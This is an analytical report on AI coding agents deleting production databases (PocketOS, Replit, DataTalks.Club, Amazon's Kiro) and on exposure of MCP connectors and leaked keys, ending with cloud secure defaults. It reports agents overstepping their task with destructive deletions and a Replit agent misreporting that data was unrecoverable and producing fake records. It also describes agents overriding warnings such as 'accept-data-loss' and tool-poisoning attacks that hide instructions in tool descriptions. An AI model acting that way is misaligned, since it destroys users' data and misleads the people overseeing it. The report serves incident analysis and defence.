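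PocketOS seems to have lost no data permanently. Crane and Railway both say that Railway restored the data, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it. Several published summaries describe the situation before the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, lists "significant data loss". The security company Cyera still reported permanent loss on 28 May, a month after the recovery. The deletion still caused disruption, and two days of improvised bookings probably took some work to merge with the restored records.

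#### Where Crane and Railway disagree

| | Crane, 25 April | Railway, 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| The token | Every token can do everything | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| The backups | They were in the deleted volume and disappeared with it | Railway also kept copies elsewhere, which survived |
| The deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the API, though the website allowed 48 hours to undo it |

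Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the token. Railway lets customers limit a token to one project or to one environment within it, which Crane's post says was impossible. But Abdelwahab does not mention an ordinary token that could add domains without also being able to delete volumes, the limit Crane most needed. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave the token too much access.

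A token limited to staging would have stopped the deletion. But this token managed custom domains, which a live service usually needs, so it may well have belonged in production. If so, limiting it to one environment might still have let the agent delete the live volume.

The two accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway says it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails, and that the deletion made backups look unavailable on its website. Crane could neither see these copies nor restore them without Railway's help. Railway has since made deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours.

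Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and reports that neither replied. Crane says that Cursor's documentation advertises guardrails against commands that could damage production. Crane also says that in December 2025 a Cursor team member admitted a critical bug in Plan Mode, a setting that should keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Crane does not say whether Plan Mode was on during the staging task, so the deletion is not clear evidence that it failed again.

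#### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote a long apology that quoted its safety rules and said it had broken every one. In a post, Crane called this "the agent on the record, in writing", and many headlines described it as a confession.

The apology is poor evidence of why the agent acted. As Live Science points out, a language model generates text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation so far. By then the conversation showed that the database had been destroyed and that the user was demanding an explanation, so an apology was likely whatever had led to the original command.

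Other evidence supports some of the apology. The command shows that the agent deleted the volume, and Crane confirms that nobody had requested the deletion. Of the five steps, the agent's reported guess that the deletion would affect only staging has the least support. It is plausible because the task was in staging, but the apology is the only evidence for it.

The apology also quotes a rule against destructive "git commands", which act on versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule did not forbid it, although its writer would surely have wanted it to. Crane sensibly concludes from this failure that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems it calls have to enforce the limits.

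### Replit and DataTalks.Club

A user of Replit, a service where people build applications by describing them to an agent, gave a much more direct instruction. According to Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* (2026), the user told the agent in July 2025 not to touch production, and the agent deleted a live database anyway. Cyera does not mention the agent searching for a credential, so it could presumably already reach the database, and the instruction may have been the only safeguard.

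The Replit case is another reason not to trust an agent's account of an accident. Cyera says the agent wrongly told the user that the database could not be recovered. A user who believes this might give up on data that a backup could restore. The user told Fortune (2025) that, with more knowledge of AI, they would have challenged what the agent said about the deletion and found that it was wrong. Cyera also says the agent generated fake records to hide the deletion. That purpose is Cyera's interpretation, and a model can produce false records without intending to deceive.

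An AI agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site for online courses, with a command that the agent's owner had approved. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), dates the deletion to 26 February 2026. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file.

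Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing systems as if they had never been built and began to create duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied an archive containing the original state file from the old computer.

The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. It then proposed running "terraform destroy", which deletes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who did not know the file had been replaced, and he let the command run. It deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups, along with two and a half years of students' work.

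The live platform became vulnerable only when the old state file returned. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which led to the duplicates, but Grigorev had already caught that mistake. The state file was accurate, and "terraform destroy" would have been reasonable with a list of duplicates. This is environment drift inside a single cleanup job, because a command chosen for temporary systems ran with a file that described production.

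AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours. One table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev accepts the blame for delegating destructive commands, and now reviews every plan and runs the commands himself. The agent had advised against combining the two websites in one Terraform setup, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

### Settings that point at production

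An agent can also cross into production without finding a new credential, if the settings for its task already point there. Prisma, which makes database management tools, describes an agent that was asked to change one field but dropped 87 tables. The project's ".env" file contained the address of the production database, and Prisma's tool did not check which environment the address belonged to.

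Prisma's error messages made this easier. When a warning blocks an unattended command, the message lists the options that override it, including "accept-data-loss". A developer who reads that name may stop to think, but an agent trying to get the command to finish may simply add the option and run it again.

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. The report also involves Prisma, so it may describe the same incident. If the report is right, a newer model than the one at PocketOS made a similar mistake, but one accident can't show whether such mistakes are becoming rarer.

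The same month, during an evaluation, OpenAI's agents reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) treats this as an accidental intrusion.

### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Amazon and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether an AI agent caused an outage at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the newspaper's report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

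Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The interruption was limited to one region and one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. No customer contacted Amazon about it. Amazon has since required a colleague's review for production access.

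*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the *Financial Times* article, also reports Amazon's defence that by default Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

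The two sides mostly disagree about the cause. Amazon's reply does not deny that Kiro made the change, and the newspaper had already included the argument about user error. To settle whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and people with similar permissions make such mistakes. Having seen no evidence of a difference does not show that Amazon looked for one. Amazon has a reason to blame the permissions because it sells Kiro, and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

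They also dispute the earlier outage, which employees linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial is about its location.

Engineers had let Kiro work on a live system, so as far as anyone has reported, it did not cross from staging. In the last step, as in the PocketOS case, the agent chose deletion as a way to fix something else.

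### How often agents exceed their task

A survey by the research firm EMA suggests that 65% of companies have seen an AI agent act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The figure is a share of companies, not of tasks, so a company that runs thousands of agent tasks a day needs only one bad result to be counted. Acting out of scope might mean anything from opening an extra file to deleting a database.

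The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The Paypers reports that among organizations with an agent-related incident, 61% had data exposed, 43% had operations disrupted and 35% lost money. None reported an incident without a material effect. This probably reflects what people call an incident more than how agents fail, since they may not count harmless mistakes. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, has a commercial interest in the result.

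#### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of cases comes from Cyera, which sells data security products. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included two incident databases, the security press, AI safety research and online discussions. They cleaned and sorted the records with a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, and they count 188 of these as direct harm by an AI system with no outside attacker.

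They sort the incidents by type:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, bypassed guardrails or added privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
| Service or physical disruption | 30 |
| Silent errors, such as invented records | 23 |

These numbers add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong to two types, or Cyera may have left the service and physical disruptions out of one total, since there are 30 of them and the totals differ by 30. Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They also define the 188 inconsistently, in one place as cases of harm to an organization without an attacker and in another as cases that involved corporate production environments.

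The second definition doesn't fit all the examples. The list includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a user's complaint that Claude Code had deleted much of a Windows drive. It also includes the exposure of customer records from a Sears chatbot, which Halamish and Tokarev themselves attribute to misconfigured storage or access controls. The Sears case is closer to the open databases of the 2010s than to an agent exceeding its task.

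The 65 deletions are the most relevant group. Halamish and Tokarev say coding agents working without a confirmation step caused most of them, but they don't say how many began in a test environment, so 65 can't serve as a count of agents that crossed into production.

Cyera's descriptions also tend towards the more alarming version of events. Cyera lists PocketOS with permanent data loss and describes the Kiro outage without Amazon's reply. These are only two of the 188 cases, but they are among the best documented, and a reader could have checked both against later reports. The descriptions of less famous cases, some of which rest on a single user's complaint, may be no more reliable.

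Cyera found 27 reported cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December, which it links to the spread of coding agents. That explanation is plausible, and wider use could cause more accidents even if each agent had become safer. People may also report accidents more readily now that such stories attract attention. Crane's post, for example, had more than 6.8 million views within days.

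Halamish and Tokarev argue that the true number of incidents is much higher because companies hide or overlook many of them. They are probably right about leaked secrets and quietly expanded permissions, which may cause no visible damage. A deleted production database is harder to hide from customers, though a company that restores it quickly may never explain the outage.

Dividing 188 by 7,246 gives 2.6%, but the 7,246 are public records about many kinds of AI trouble, so this is not a failure rate for agents. Calculating one would require the number of similar tasks that agents completed without harm, which neither Cyera's list nor the two surveys include.

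### Whether to blame the agent or its permissions

Amazon's defence of Kiro is the clearest statement of the view that permissions are the cause, and that an agent, like any other program, does damage when somebody gives it too much access. Some of Crane's critics said much the same about PocketOS. Crane's reply, quoted in Information Age, was "Didn't give it access, it found it."

That answer is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that can read a file containing a key has the key's access, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. But Crane has identified something companies easily miss, since an administrator who lists what an agent can do will probably include its connectors and forget the files it can read.

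Railway puts more emphasis on the agent's behavior. Cooper called it a "rogue customer AI", though he also mentioned the token's full permissions and the API's missing delay. Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it and that production and staging mean different things, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. A person who realizes they have made a mistake also tends to stop and ask for help. Cyera similarly argues that agents treat restrictions as obstacles to their goals.

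Each company's explanation suits its interests. Amazon, which sells an agent, blames permissions, while Railway, which sells hosting, stresses the agent's behaviour. Crane blamed both suppliers and said little about PocketOS's own decision to keep its only other usable backup three months out of date. Their arguments may still be right, and Railway did admit faults in its product.

The PocketOS accident depended on both the agent's behaviour and its permissions. If the agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked, the token would probably have stayed unused in its file. But the agent could not have deleted the volume without a credential that allowed it. An agent's behaviour affects how likely an accident is, while its permissions limit the damage it can do.

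Permissions are the better place to start, because a company can check what a token allows before a task begins but can't predict how an agent will respond to every error. A narrower token also limits what a thief or careless employee could do with it. Crane was angry at Cursor in the post but reached a similar view, asking mainly for changes to tokens, confirmations and backups.

Still, some tasks need dangerous permissions. Grigorev wanted the duplicates deleted, so the agent needed permission to delete. It also had to know which systems were duplicates, and Grigorev had to notice when it lost track of them.

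## What the older record predicts for agent connectors

The history of open databases, debug pages, leaked keys and forgotten test accounts suggests four predictions about agent connectors. Each could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary defaults expose more connectors than novel attacks do | Surveys in which attacks specific to agents outnumber missing logins |
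| Most exposed connectors are harmless, and a few with real authority cause most of the loss | Losses spread over many small servers |
| Most leaked connector keys outlive the project that needed them | More than half of the keys dead within two years |
| Abandoned pilots become ways in | Break-ins almost entirely through connectors in active use |

Only the prediction about defaults has had a fair test so far.

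### Missing logins and poisoned tools

Tool poisoning is the most discussed attack specific to MCP. An attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which a language model reads before choosing which tool to call. The description of a weather tool might include an instruction to open a file of passwords first and not mention it to the user. Open databases had no equivalent, so if this attack were common, the older record would be a poor guide.

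Kraishan looked for tool poisoning in the registry census and found none in 14,353 servers, while the same scan flagged 1,373 for open exposure. Kraishan calculates that the true rate of poisoning is at most 0.027%, but that limit is too low. The scanner extracted tool descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories and could not have found hidden instructions in the rest of the census. The same calculation with 4,238 gives a limit of about 0.09%, still far below the corrected 6.83% for open exposure. Neither limit covers instructions that an attacker has disguised, because the scanner looks for known phrasings.

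Padilla reports signs of tool poisoning on 47 of 414 live servers, or 11%. Padilla's broader definition probably explains much of the conflict. The program also flags a server whose tools change during a session without notice, which can be an ordinary update. Another check sends the server a fake tool definition and looks for it in later replies, so a server that repeats its input might fail. Padilla has not yet measured how often the program raises false alarms. Even if every flagged server is poisoned, 11% is less than the 23% of servers in Padilla's third scan that let anyone run tools.

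The prediction has therefore held for exposure, but the largest losses may have other causes. Mittwald, a German web host, offered an MCP server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in the server to read its users' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. The server was a finished product with a software flaw, not a test tool left open.

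### Which connectors cause the losses

Mittwald's server fits the prediction about authority, since one connector had access to many customers' accounts. It is only one case, though, and nobody has added up the losses for each server, so the prediction remains plausible but untested.

A server with no data behind it can still be useful to an attacker. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attacks on decoy servers included cryptomining, which uses the machine's computing power to earn cryptocurrency. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that an intruder used one of the company's decoy AI systems to run an automated hacking agent against a French online shop. An owner who thinks of a server as an empty experiment may therefore pay for an intruder's computing or host an attack on a stranger. Each loss is probably small,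 but there could be many.

The harmless share may also be shrinking. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) summarizes work by Stein, who analyzed 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories. Tools that change something rather than only read it rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### Why a count of servers is not a count of breaches

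A rough formula shows how much a count of open servers leaves out:

expected harm = N × d × p × f

- N is the number of servers that accept anyone.
- d is the share of them with real data behind them.
- p is the share of those whose tools are powerful enough to do damage.
- f is the chance that an attacker finds such a server while it is open.

The multiplication gives a number of servers. Estimating the financial loss would also require the average loss per server, and not every attacker who finds a server exploits it.

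Researchers have measured N fairly well, and Zhou and colleagues' count of 3,233 servers without authentication is a reasonable figure. They have only a rough estimate of p. Padilla's third scan found 106 servers that let anyone run tools and rated 41 servers critical, a rating meant for those that let strangers run system commands. If all 41 were among the 106, p was about 39%. That figure is partly inferred from the tools' names and descriptions, and it leaves out read-only tools, which can still leak a customer list.

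Nobody has measured d. If p is 39% and attackers find every server, the product is about 13 servers when 1% of the 3,233 have real data behind them, and about 250 when 20% do. The 1% and 20% are invented, but no published count rules out either one. The value of p also comes from a different set of servers, and it may differ between demonstrations and live systems.

The gap exists partly for ethical reasons, because checking whether a stranger's customer records are real means reading them. Padilla, for example, confirmed one database flaw from the size of the server's reply and kept none of the contents. It would be safer to ask the owners of a random sample of open servers whether their records are real, though owners of abandoned experiments might not answer.

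### How soon attackers find a connector

The chance of discovery, f, is the term with the most new evidence. Santander Pelaez (2026), in *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, examined 14 days of logs from one small web host. The host ran no MCP server, but 49 internet addresses sent it a correctly formed MCP handshake. Visitors also requested, by exact name, the files in which coding assistants keep their connector settings and credentials. For some credential files, they only checked whether the file existed, which saves time when scanning many machines.

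Santander Pelaez, who writes for the SANS Internet Storm Center, thinks the 49 addresses point to a broad, distributed scan rather than one researcher's work. That is probably right, but one operator can use several addresses. In a separate case, hrbrmstr traced six addresses to a single operator (*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, 2026). Censys and academic teams also send handshakes, so some of the 49 may have been harmless. The requests for credential files are much harder to explain as research. The old targets also remained popular, with Spring Boot Actuator pages drawing more requests than any other category in the logs.

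Decoy servers, or honeypots, provide the best timings of how soon attacks reach a new server. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* ("AWS decoy test: AI agent races through 94 intrusion commands in under 13 minutes"), the median time before an attack on AI software reached a new decoy in MadPot, AWS's large honeypot network, fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest arrived in 87 seconds. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, reports a first malicious request within five hours across 14 decoys. Lenhard's decoys imitated software for running language models, and AWS's median covers AI software in general, so neither figure is specific to MCP servers.

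If attacks arrive at a constant average rate, AWS's medians give the chance that at least one reaches a server while it is open. The formula is f = 1 − 0.5^(t/m), where t is the time the server stays open and m is the median:

| Time open | At the 2024 median | At the 2026 median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3% | 32% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 96% |
| 3 days | 92% | Nearly 100% |

Real attacks come in bursts, so these figures are only a guide. They may be too high for a connector on a shared hosting platform, where a scanner often needs the server's name as well as its address.

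#### From scanning to exploitation

Attackers found MCP servers before they started exploiting them. In late 2025 GreyNoise set up one decoy type without a login, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's machine with an exposed key. Scanners found every decoy within days, but none tried an attack specific to MCP. *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, calls it strange that the decoys recorded no internet-wide scanning by security vendors. By the end of January 2026, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the traffic in one investigation of attacks on AI systems, according to Techzine.

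Exploitation followed within months. AlienVault OTX's *AI-Native security platform*, an entry on a threat-sharing site, describes an MCP decoy that required no login and ran from May to July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 communicated over MCP, and 24 exploited it, running 628 shell commands, reading 255 files and looking up stored secrets 248 times. Somebody later tried three of the stolen credentials on a live AWS account. Although only 2.4% of the sources exploited the decoy, one hostile source among hundreds is enough to compromise a server.

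AWS then recorded an AI agent attacking a decoy MCP server stocked with fake tools that seemed to return cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent picked out the credential tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. The descriptions that help a customer's agent choose a tool can evidently also help an attacker's agent. The test shows how fast an attack can go, but its timings may not be typical because few real servers would offer an intruder such a convenient tool.

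### How many leaked keys will still work

GitGuardian found 2,117 working secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub. If they last as long as the older leaked secrets that the company retested, the number still working is 2,117 multiplied by the survival rate for each age:

| Age of the leak | Survival rate | Keys still working |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 year | 77% | 2,117 × 0.77 = 1,630 |
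| 1 to 2 years | 70% | 2,117 × 0.70 = 1,482 |
| 2 to 3 years | 66% | 2,117 × 0.66 = 1,397 |
| 3 to 4 years | 64% | 2,117 × 0.64 = 1,355 |

At the same rates, about 190 of the roughly 300 PostgreSQL connection strings among them would still open a database after three to four years.

This calculation assumes that GitGuardian tested each key soon after the leak. If it tested them all at the end of the year, the 2,117 keys still worked after the period in which owners cancel the most keys. The multiplier would then be 0.64 divided by 0.77, or 0.83, which leaves about 1,760 working keys. Most of the keys would still work under either assumption.

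The projection can be tested in January 2027, when the keys will be one to two years old and about 1,480 should still work. If fewer than 1,059 do, half the original number, that would count against the prediction. The test would not show directly that keys outlive their projects, because nobody has recorded when the projects ended. But many MCP servers disappear within days, and a key that lasts three years will outlive nearly any pilot.

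Keys for AI services might not follow the older pattern, and there are reasons to expect a difference in either direction. Thieves use them quickly and visibly. When hrbrmstr planted 53 fake AWS credentials on decoy machines, the thief tried to use them on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of each theft. An owner who gets a large bill or runs out of credit has a strong reason to cancel the key. Some providers also revoke keys that researchers report.

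On the other hand, many people sign up for an AI service to try it once. If the account has a small free allowance, a thief can use it up without the owner ever seeing a bill. MCP files also contain several kinds of secrets. Google keys were the largest group at 19%, followed by the PostgreSQL strings, and a stolen database password can go unnoticed because reading a table costs the owner nothing. The older rates are a reasonable starting point for the whole group, but they could easily be wrong for any one service.

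### Abandoned pilots

An abandoned pilot can leave behind a running server, a working credential or a web address that other people's agents still call. The web address is the least familiar danger. *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), written by a researcher at OX Security, reports that the company checked 5,095 host names from five MCP registries and found that 2.3%, or about 117, no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server, perhaps with a key attached.

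Six out of 5,095 is a small number, and it is unclear whether any agent still calls those addresses. Abandonment seems common, since 2,548 registered servers in Kraishan's census pointed to code repositories that no longer existed or had become private. Servers with archived repositories, which their owners had marked as finished, also had about 1.5 times the odds of a serious finding. The margin of error runs from 1.05 to 2.2 times, so the true difference could be slight.

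Attackers target development tools. Web developers use a program called Vite to preview a site while they work on it. Vite's developers fixed a critical flaw in its preview server on 10 November 2026. HoneyLabs' *Exposed Vite dev servers are being hunted for .env files* reports that the first exploit reached the company's decoys five days later. The attackers looked for settings files, AWS credentials and the configuration of Anthropic's coding agent. A preview server on an abandoned project is unlikely ever to get the fix.

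None of this evidence documents a break-in through an abandoned MCP pilot. Support for the prediction still comes mainly from older systems, such as Microsoft's test application and the McHire test account. MCP is only two years old, so few of its pilots have been abandoned for as long as those systems were.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An open database did nothing until a stranger connected to it, whereas an agent can cause damage with no intruder at all. In the disputed outage at AWS in December 2025, Docker says the agent was running with the engineer's full credentials. Closing every port would not have prevented that. For such accidents, the chance of discovery drops out of the formula, which becomes:

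expected accidents = tasks × chance of a destructive mistake × share of tasks in which the agent's permissions reach production

No public source gives all three terms, and the older record helps little with the second. A trial run in staging will often reveal a script's mistake because the script repeats it every time, but an agent may do a task correctly fifty times and then respond differently to an unexpected error.

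MCP servers also seem to have much shorter lives than the databases did, since 41.6% of them vanished between two of Padilla's scans. A short-lived server has less time to collect valuable data, but at the 2026 attack rate, attackers are still likely to find it unless it closes within an hour or two. Short lives also make repairs harder to check because, as Padilla points out, a server that vanishes after a warning may come back at another address with the same flaw.

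### Weaknesses of the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Zenity says it turns what its decoys record into detection rules for its product, and OX Security's article ends with an invitation to a webinar. This commercial interest is more likely to bias which results companies publish and how they describe them than the counts themselves, though GreyNoise, which also sells security products, published a result in which nothing happened. *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* (Sugue, 2026) reports that attempts to exploit AI systems rose from about 680,000 to 6.2 million. AWS recorded those attempts on its own decoys, so adding more decoys would also raise the number.

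Automated scanners can make almost any group of servers look dangerous. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a study in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of MCP servers as risky, a signal the study itself calls unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. Kraishan checked a sample of each type of finding by hand, which is unusual. Only 7 of 42 warnings about command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands, were real, so the raw count was about six times the true number. One person did all the checking, and another might have judged some cases differently.

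Public cases are a poor sample of failures because a deleted database is much harder to hide than a stolen copy, and an owner who notices a theft may have no duty to tell anyone. The known cases therefore probably overstate the share of harm that comes from agents' mistakes and understate the share from theft.

The lack of denominators is the hardest problem for outsiders to fix. The honeypot studies count attacks on decoys, but nobody knows how many real servers the same attackers reached. Incident lists record accidents but not the tasks that went well. Hosting companies and agent makers can see in their logs how many connectors run, how long they last and how often an agent deletes something. They could supply some of the missing figures, but they have little commercial reason to publish them.

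## Safer defaults and what they achieved

A new default can look more successful than it is. The number of open MongoDB servers fell by about 90% in the decade around that company's change, but ransom attacks and a shift to hosted databases came in the same years. Three kinds of evidence help to separate the effect of a default from everything else:

- Somebody has measured exposure in the same way before and after the change.
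- New deployments do better than old ones. A default usually applies only to what people create after the change, whereas news of an attack should affect both.
- Similar systems whose default stayed the same did not improve as much.

Most of the figures for cloud services come from Datadog, which sells monitoring software and publishes a yearly report on the settings of thousands of its customers. These companies are not a random sample, and the group changes each year, so small differences between editions mean little.

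### Public storage

Amazon S3 is AWS's file storage service, and a bucket is a top-level folder in it. An owner can make a bucket public, which suits website images but not a list of customers. AWS's Block Public Access setting overrides any other setting that would make the bucket public. Since April 2023, AWS has turned it on for every new bucket, so an owner who wants a public one has to turn it off first. Microsoft made a similar change in November 2023 for new storage accounts in Azure, where the equivalent of a bucket is a blob container.

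Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) compares two years:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets with public access blocked | 73% | 79% |
| S3 buckets effectively public | 1.5% | 1.48% |
| Azure containers effectively public | 5% | 2.6% |

Between 2023 and 2024, the block was turned on for a larger share of S3 buckets, but the share of public buckets hardly changed. A bucket with the block on cannot be public, so all the public buckets must be unblocked. They made up about 5.6% of unblocked buckets in 2023 (1.5 divided by 27) and about 7% in 2024 (1.48 divided by 21). The block therefore seems to have been applied mostly to buckets that were private anyway.

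The default may still have worked. Some buckets are public on purpose, and no default should close those. Without the change, careless owners might have opened many of the new buckets and raised the public share. Datadog published its 2023 figure seven months after AWS's change, so there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. Separate rates for buckets created before and after April 2023 would largely settle the question, but Datadog doesn't give them.

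Tafani-Dereeper (2025) reports in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* that the spread of blocking had levelled off by October 2025. This is a little surprising, since every new bucket now starts with the block on. One possible reason is that companies rarely replace their buckets, even though they may rebuild their servers every few weeks, and AWS's default does not cover buckets created before the change.

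The Azure figures are better evidence. The 5% dates from about the time of Microsoft's change, so it can serve as a baseline. A year later, 42% of containers were in storage accounts that blocked public access. If all of those accounts were new and the remaining containers were still public at the old rate, 2.9% of all containers would be public (5% × 0.58), which is close to the measured 2.6%. The new default could therefore explain most of the fall, but only if few owners were blocking public access before the change. As a rough comparison, S3's public share stayed flat over the same year, so cloud customers in general were probably not closing their public storage in large numbers.

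Datadog concludes from both services that secure defaults are "extremely powerful". Azure's numbers support this much better than Amazon's do.

### IMDSv2

The intruder at Capital One got the firewall's credentials by making it relay a request to AWS's metadata service. IMDSv1, the original version of that service, answers any simple request, so the same attack works whenever an attacker can make a program on the server fetch a web address. Under IMDSv2, the program must first request a session token with a different type of request, then attach it to the next one. Most attacks of this kind can only make a program fetch an address, so they can't get the token.

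A server can accept both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2, in which case an attacker can use the older version. The protection is complete only if the owner enforces IMDSv2 by turning IMDSv1 off.

AWS made IMDSv2 enforcement a default in stages. In late 2022 it let the creators of machine images, the templates for new servers, enforce IMDSv2 on every server made from their images, and it turned this on for its own Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024 it added a setting that enforces IMDSv2 on all new servers in a region, but customers have to turn it on. Tafani-Dereeper wrote in 2025 that new servers still often accepted both IMDSv1 and IMDSv2. Azure and Google Cloud enforce similar protection by default.

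The share of servers with enforcement rose from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, according to Datadog Security Labs' *From detection to enforcement*, and to about half in 2025. The 2026 edition of Datadog's report no longer gives the figure. Datadog's report also gives a higher number for 2024, 47%, but that is the average across organizations, so a company with ten servers counts as much as one with ten thousand.

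IMDSv2 is the best documented of these changes because Datadog reported enforcement by server age as well as the overall rise, which alone could reflect wider awareness of the problem. In 2024, 42% of servers launched in the previous two weeks enforced IMDSv2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old.

Part of that gap may have other causes. A team that runs a server for over a year without rebuilding it probably changes little, and might lag on security whatever the default. People who set up a new server may also follow current advice and choose IMDSv2 themselves. Even among the newest servers, 58% still accepted the old version more than four years after AWS introduced the new one.

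Datadog found that 70% of servers had used only IMDSv2 in the previous two weeks, but only 32% enforced it. The owners of more than half of the remaining servers, or over a third of all servers, could apparently have turned off IMDSv1 without breaking anything, although two weeks of logs would miss a job that runs once a month.

All these figures describe a setting and not thefts. Nobody has counted the break-ins that IMDSv2 prevented.

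### GitHub's block on recognized secrets

GitHub's push protection scans code while a developer is uploading it. If it finds a string in a format GitHub recognizes as a key, it blocks the upload and asks the developer to remove the string. Any user could turn this on from August 2023. At the end of February 2024, GitHub began turning it on for everyone who uploads to a public repository (GitHub, *Keeping secrets out of public repositories*, 2024). The scanner then covered more than 200 types of key from over 180 services.

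This default applies to new uploads in old repositories as well as new ones. It can't help with keys that are already public, most of which keep working for years. Developers can also bypass the block by declaring that the key is safe, or turn push protection off.

GitHub said in 2025 that the default had blocked "millions of secrets" and that push protection was stopping several every minute. These statements are consistent, since one block a minute is about 526,000 a year. In the first eight weeks of 2024, just before the rollout, GitHub had detected over a million leaked secrets in public repositories, or about 12 a minute. Several blocks a minute would be a sizable share of that rate.

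The comparison is rough, though, because the later rate may include private repositories, whose owners can pay for the same protection. GitHub's announcements also don't report how often developers bypassed the block, and a real key pushed past it is still leaked. Some bypasses will have been correct, because the scanner sometimes flags strings that aren't secrets. GitHub cites a 2023 comparison of scanning tools in which 75% of the findings from GitHub's scanner were real secrets, the best result of any tool. The rest were false alarms, and developers who see several may get used to clicking past the warning. The 75% figure doesn't measure how many real secrets the scanner missed.

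#### Why leaks can grow while the block works

GitHub counted more than 39 million leaked secrets in 2024, the first year of the new default. At the rate of early 2024, public repositories would have leaked about 6.5 million in a year, so GitHub's total probably covers private repositories or a wider class of secrets. It is therefore not a count of the secrets that push protection failed to block.

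Total leaks can rise under a perfectly good block if people upload more code. Public uploads grew by 43% in 2025, according to GitGuardian. Suppose developers try to upload 100 secrets in the year before a block begins. GitHub recognizes the format of half of them, and the block stops 80% of those. Then uploads grow by 43% a year for two years, which roughly doubles everything (1.43 × 1.43 = 2.04):

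| | Before the block | With the block, same uploads | With the block, two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized types leaked | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Other types leaked | 50 | 50 | 102 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 122 |

The total ends 22% higher than it started, but without the block it would have been 204. Anyone who looked only at the total would conclude that the block achieved nothing.

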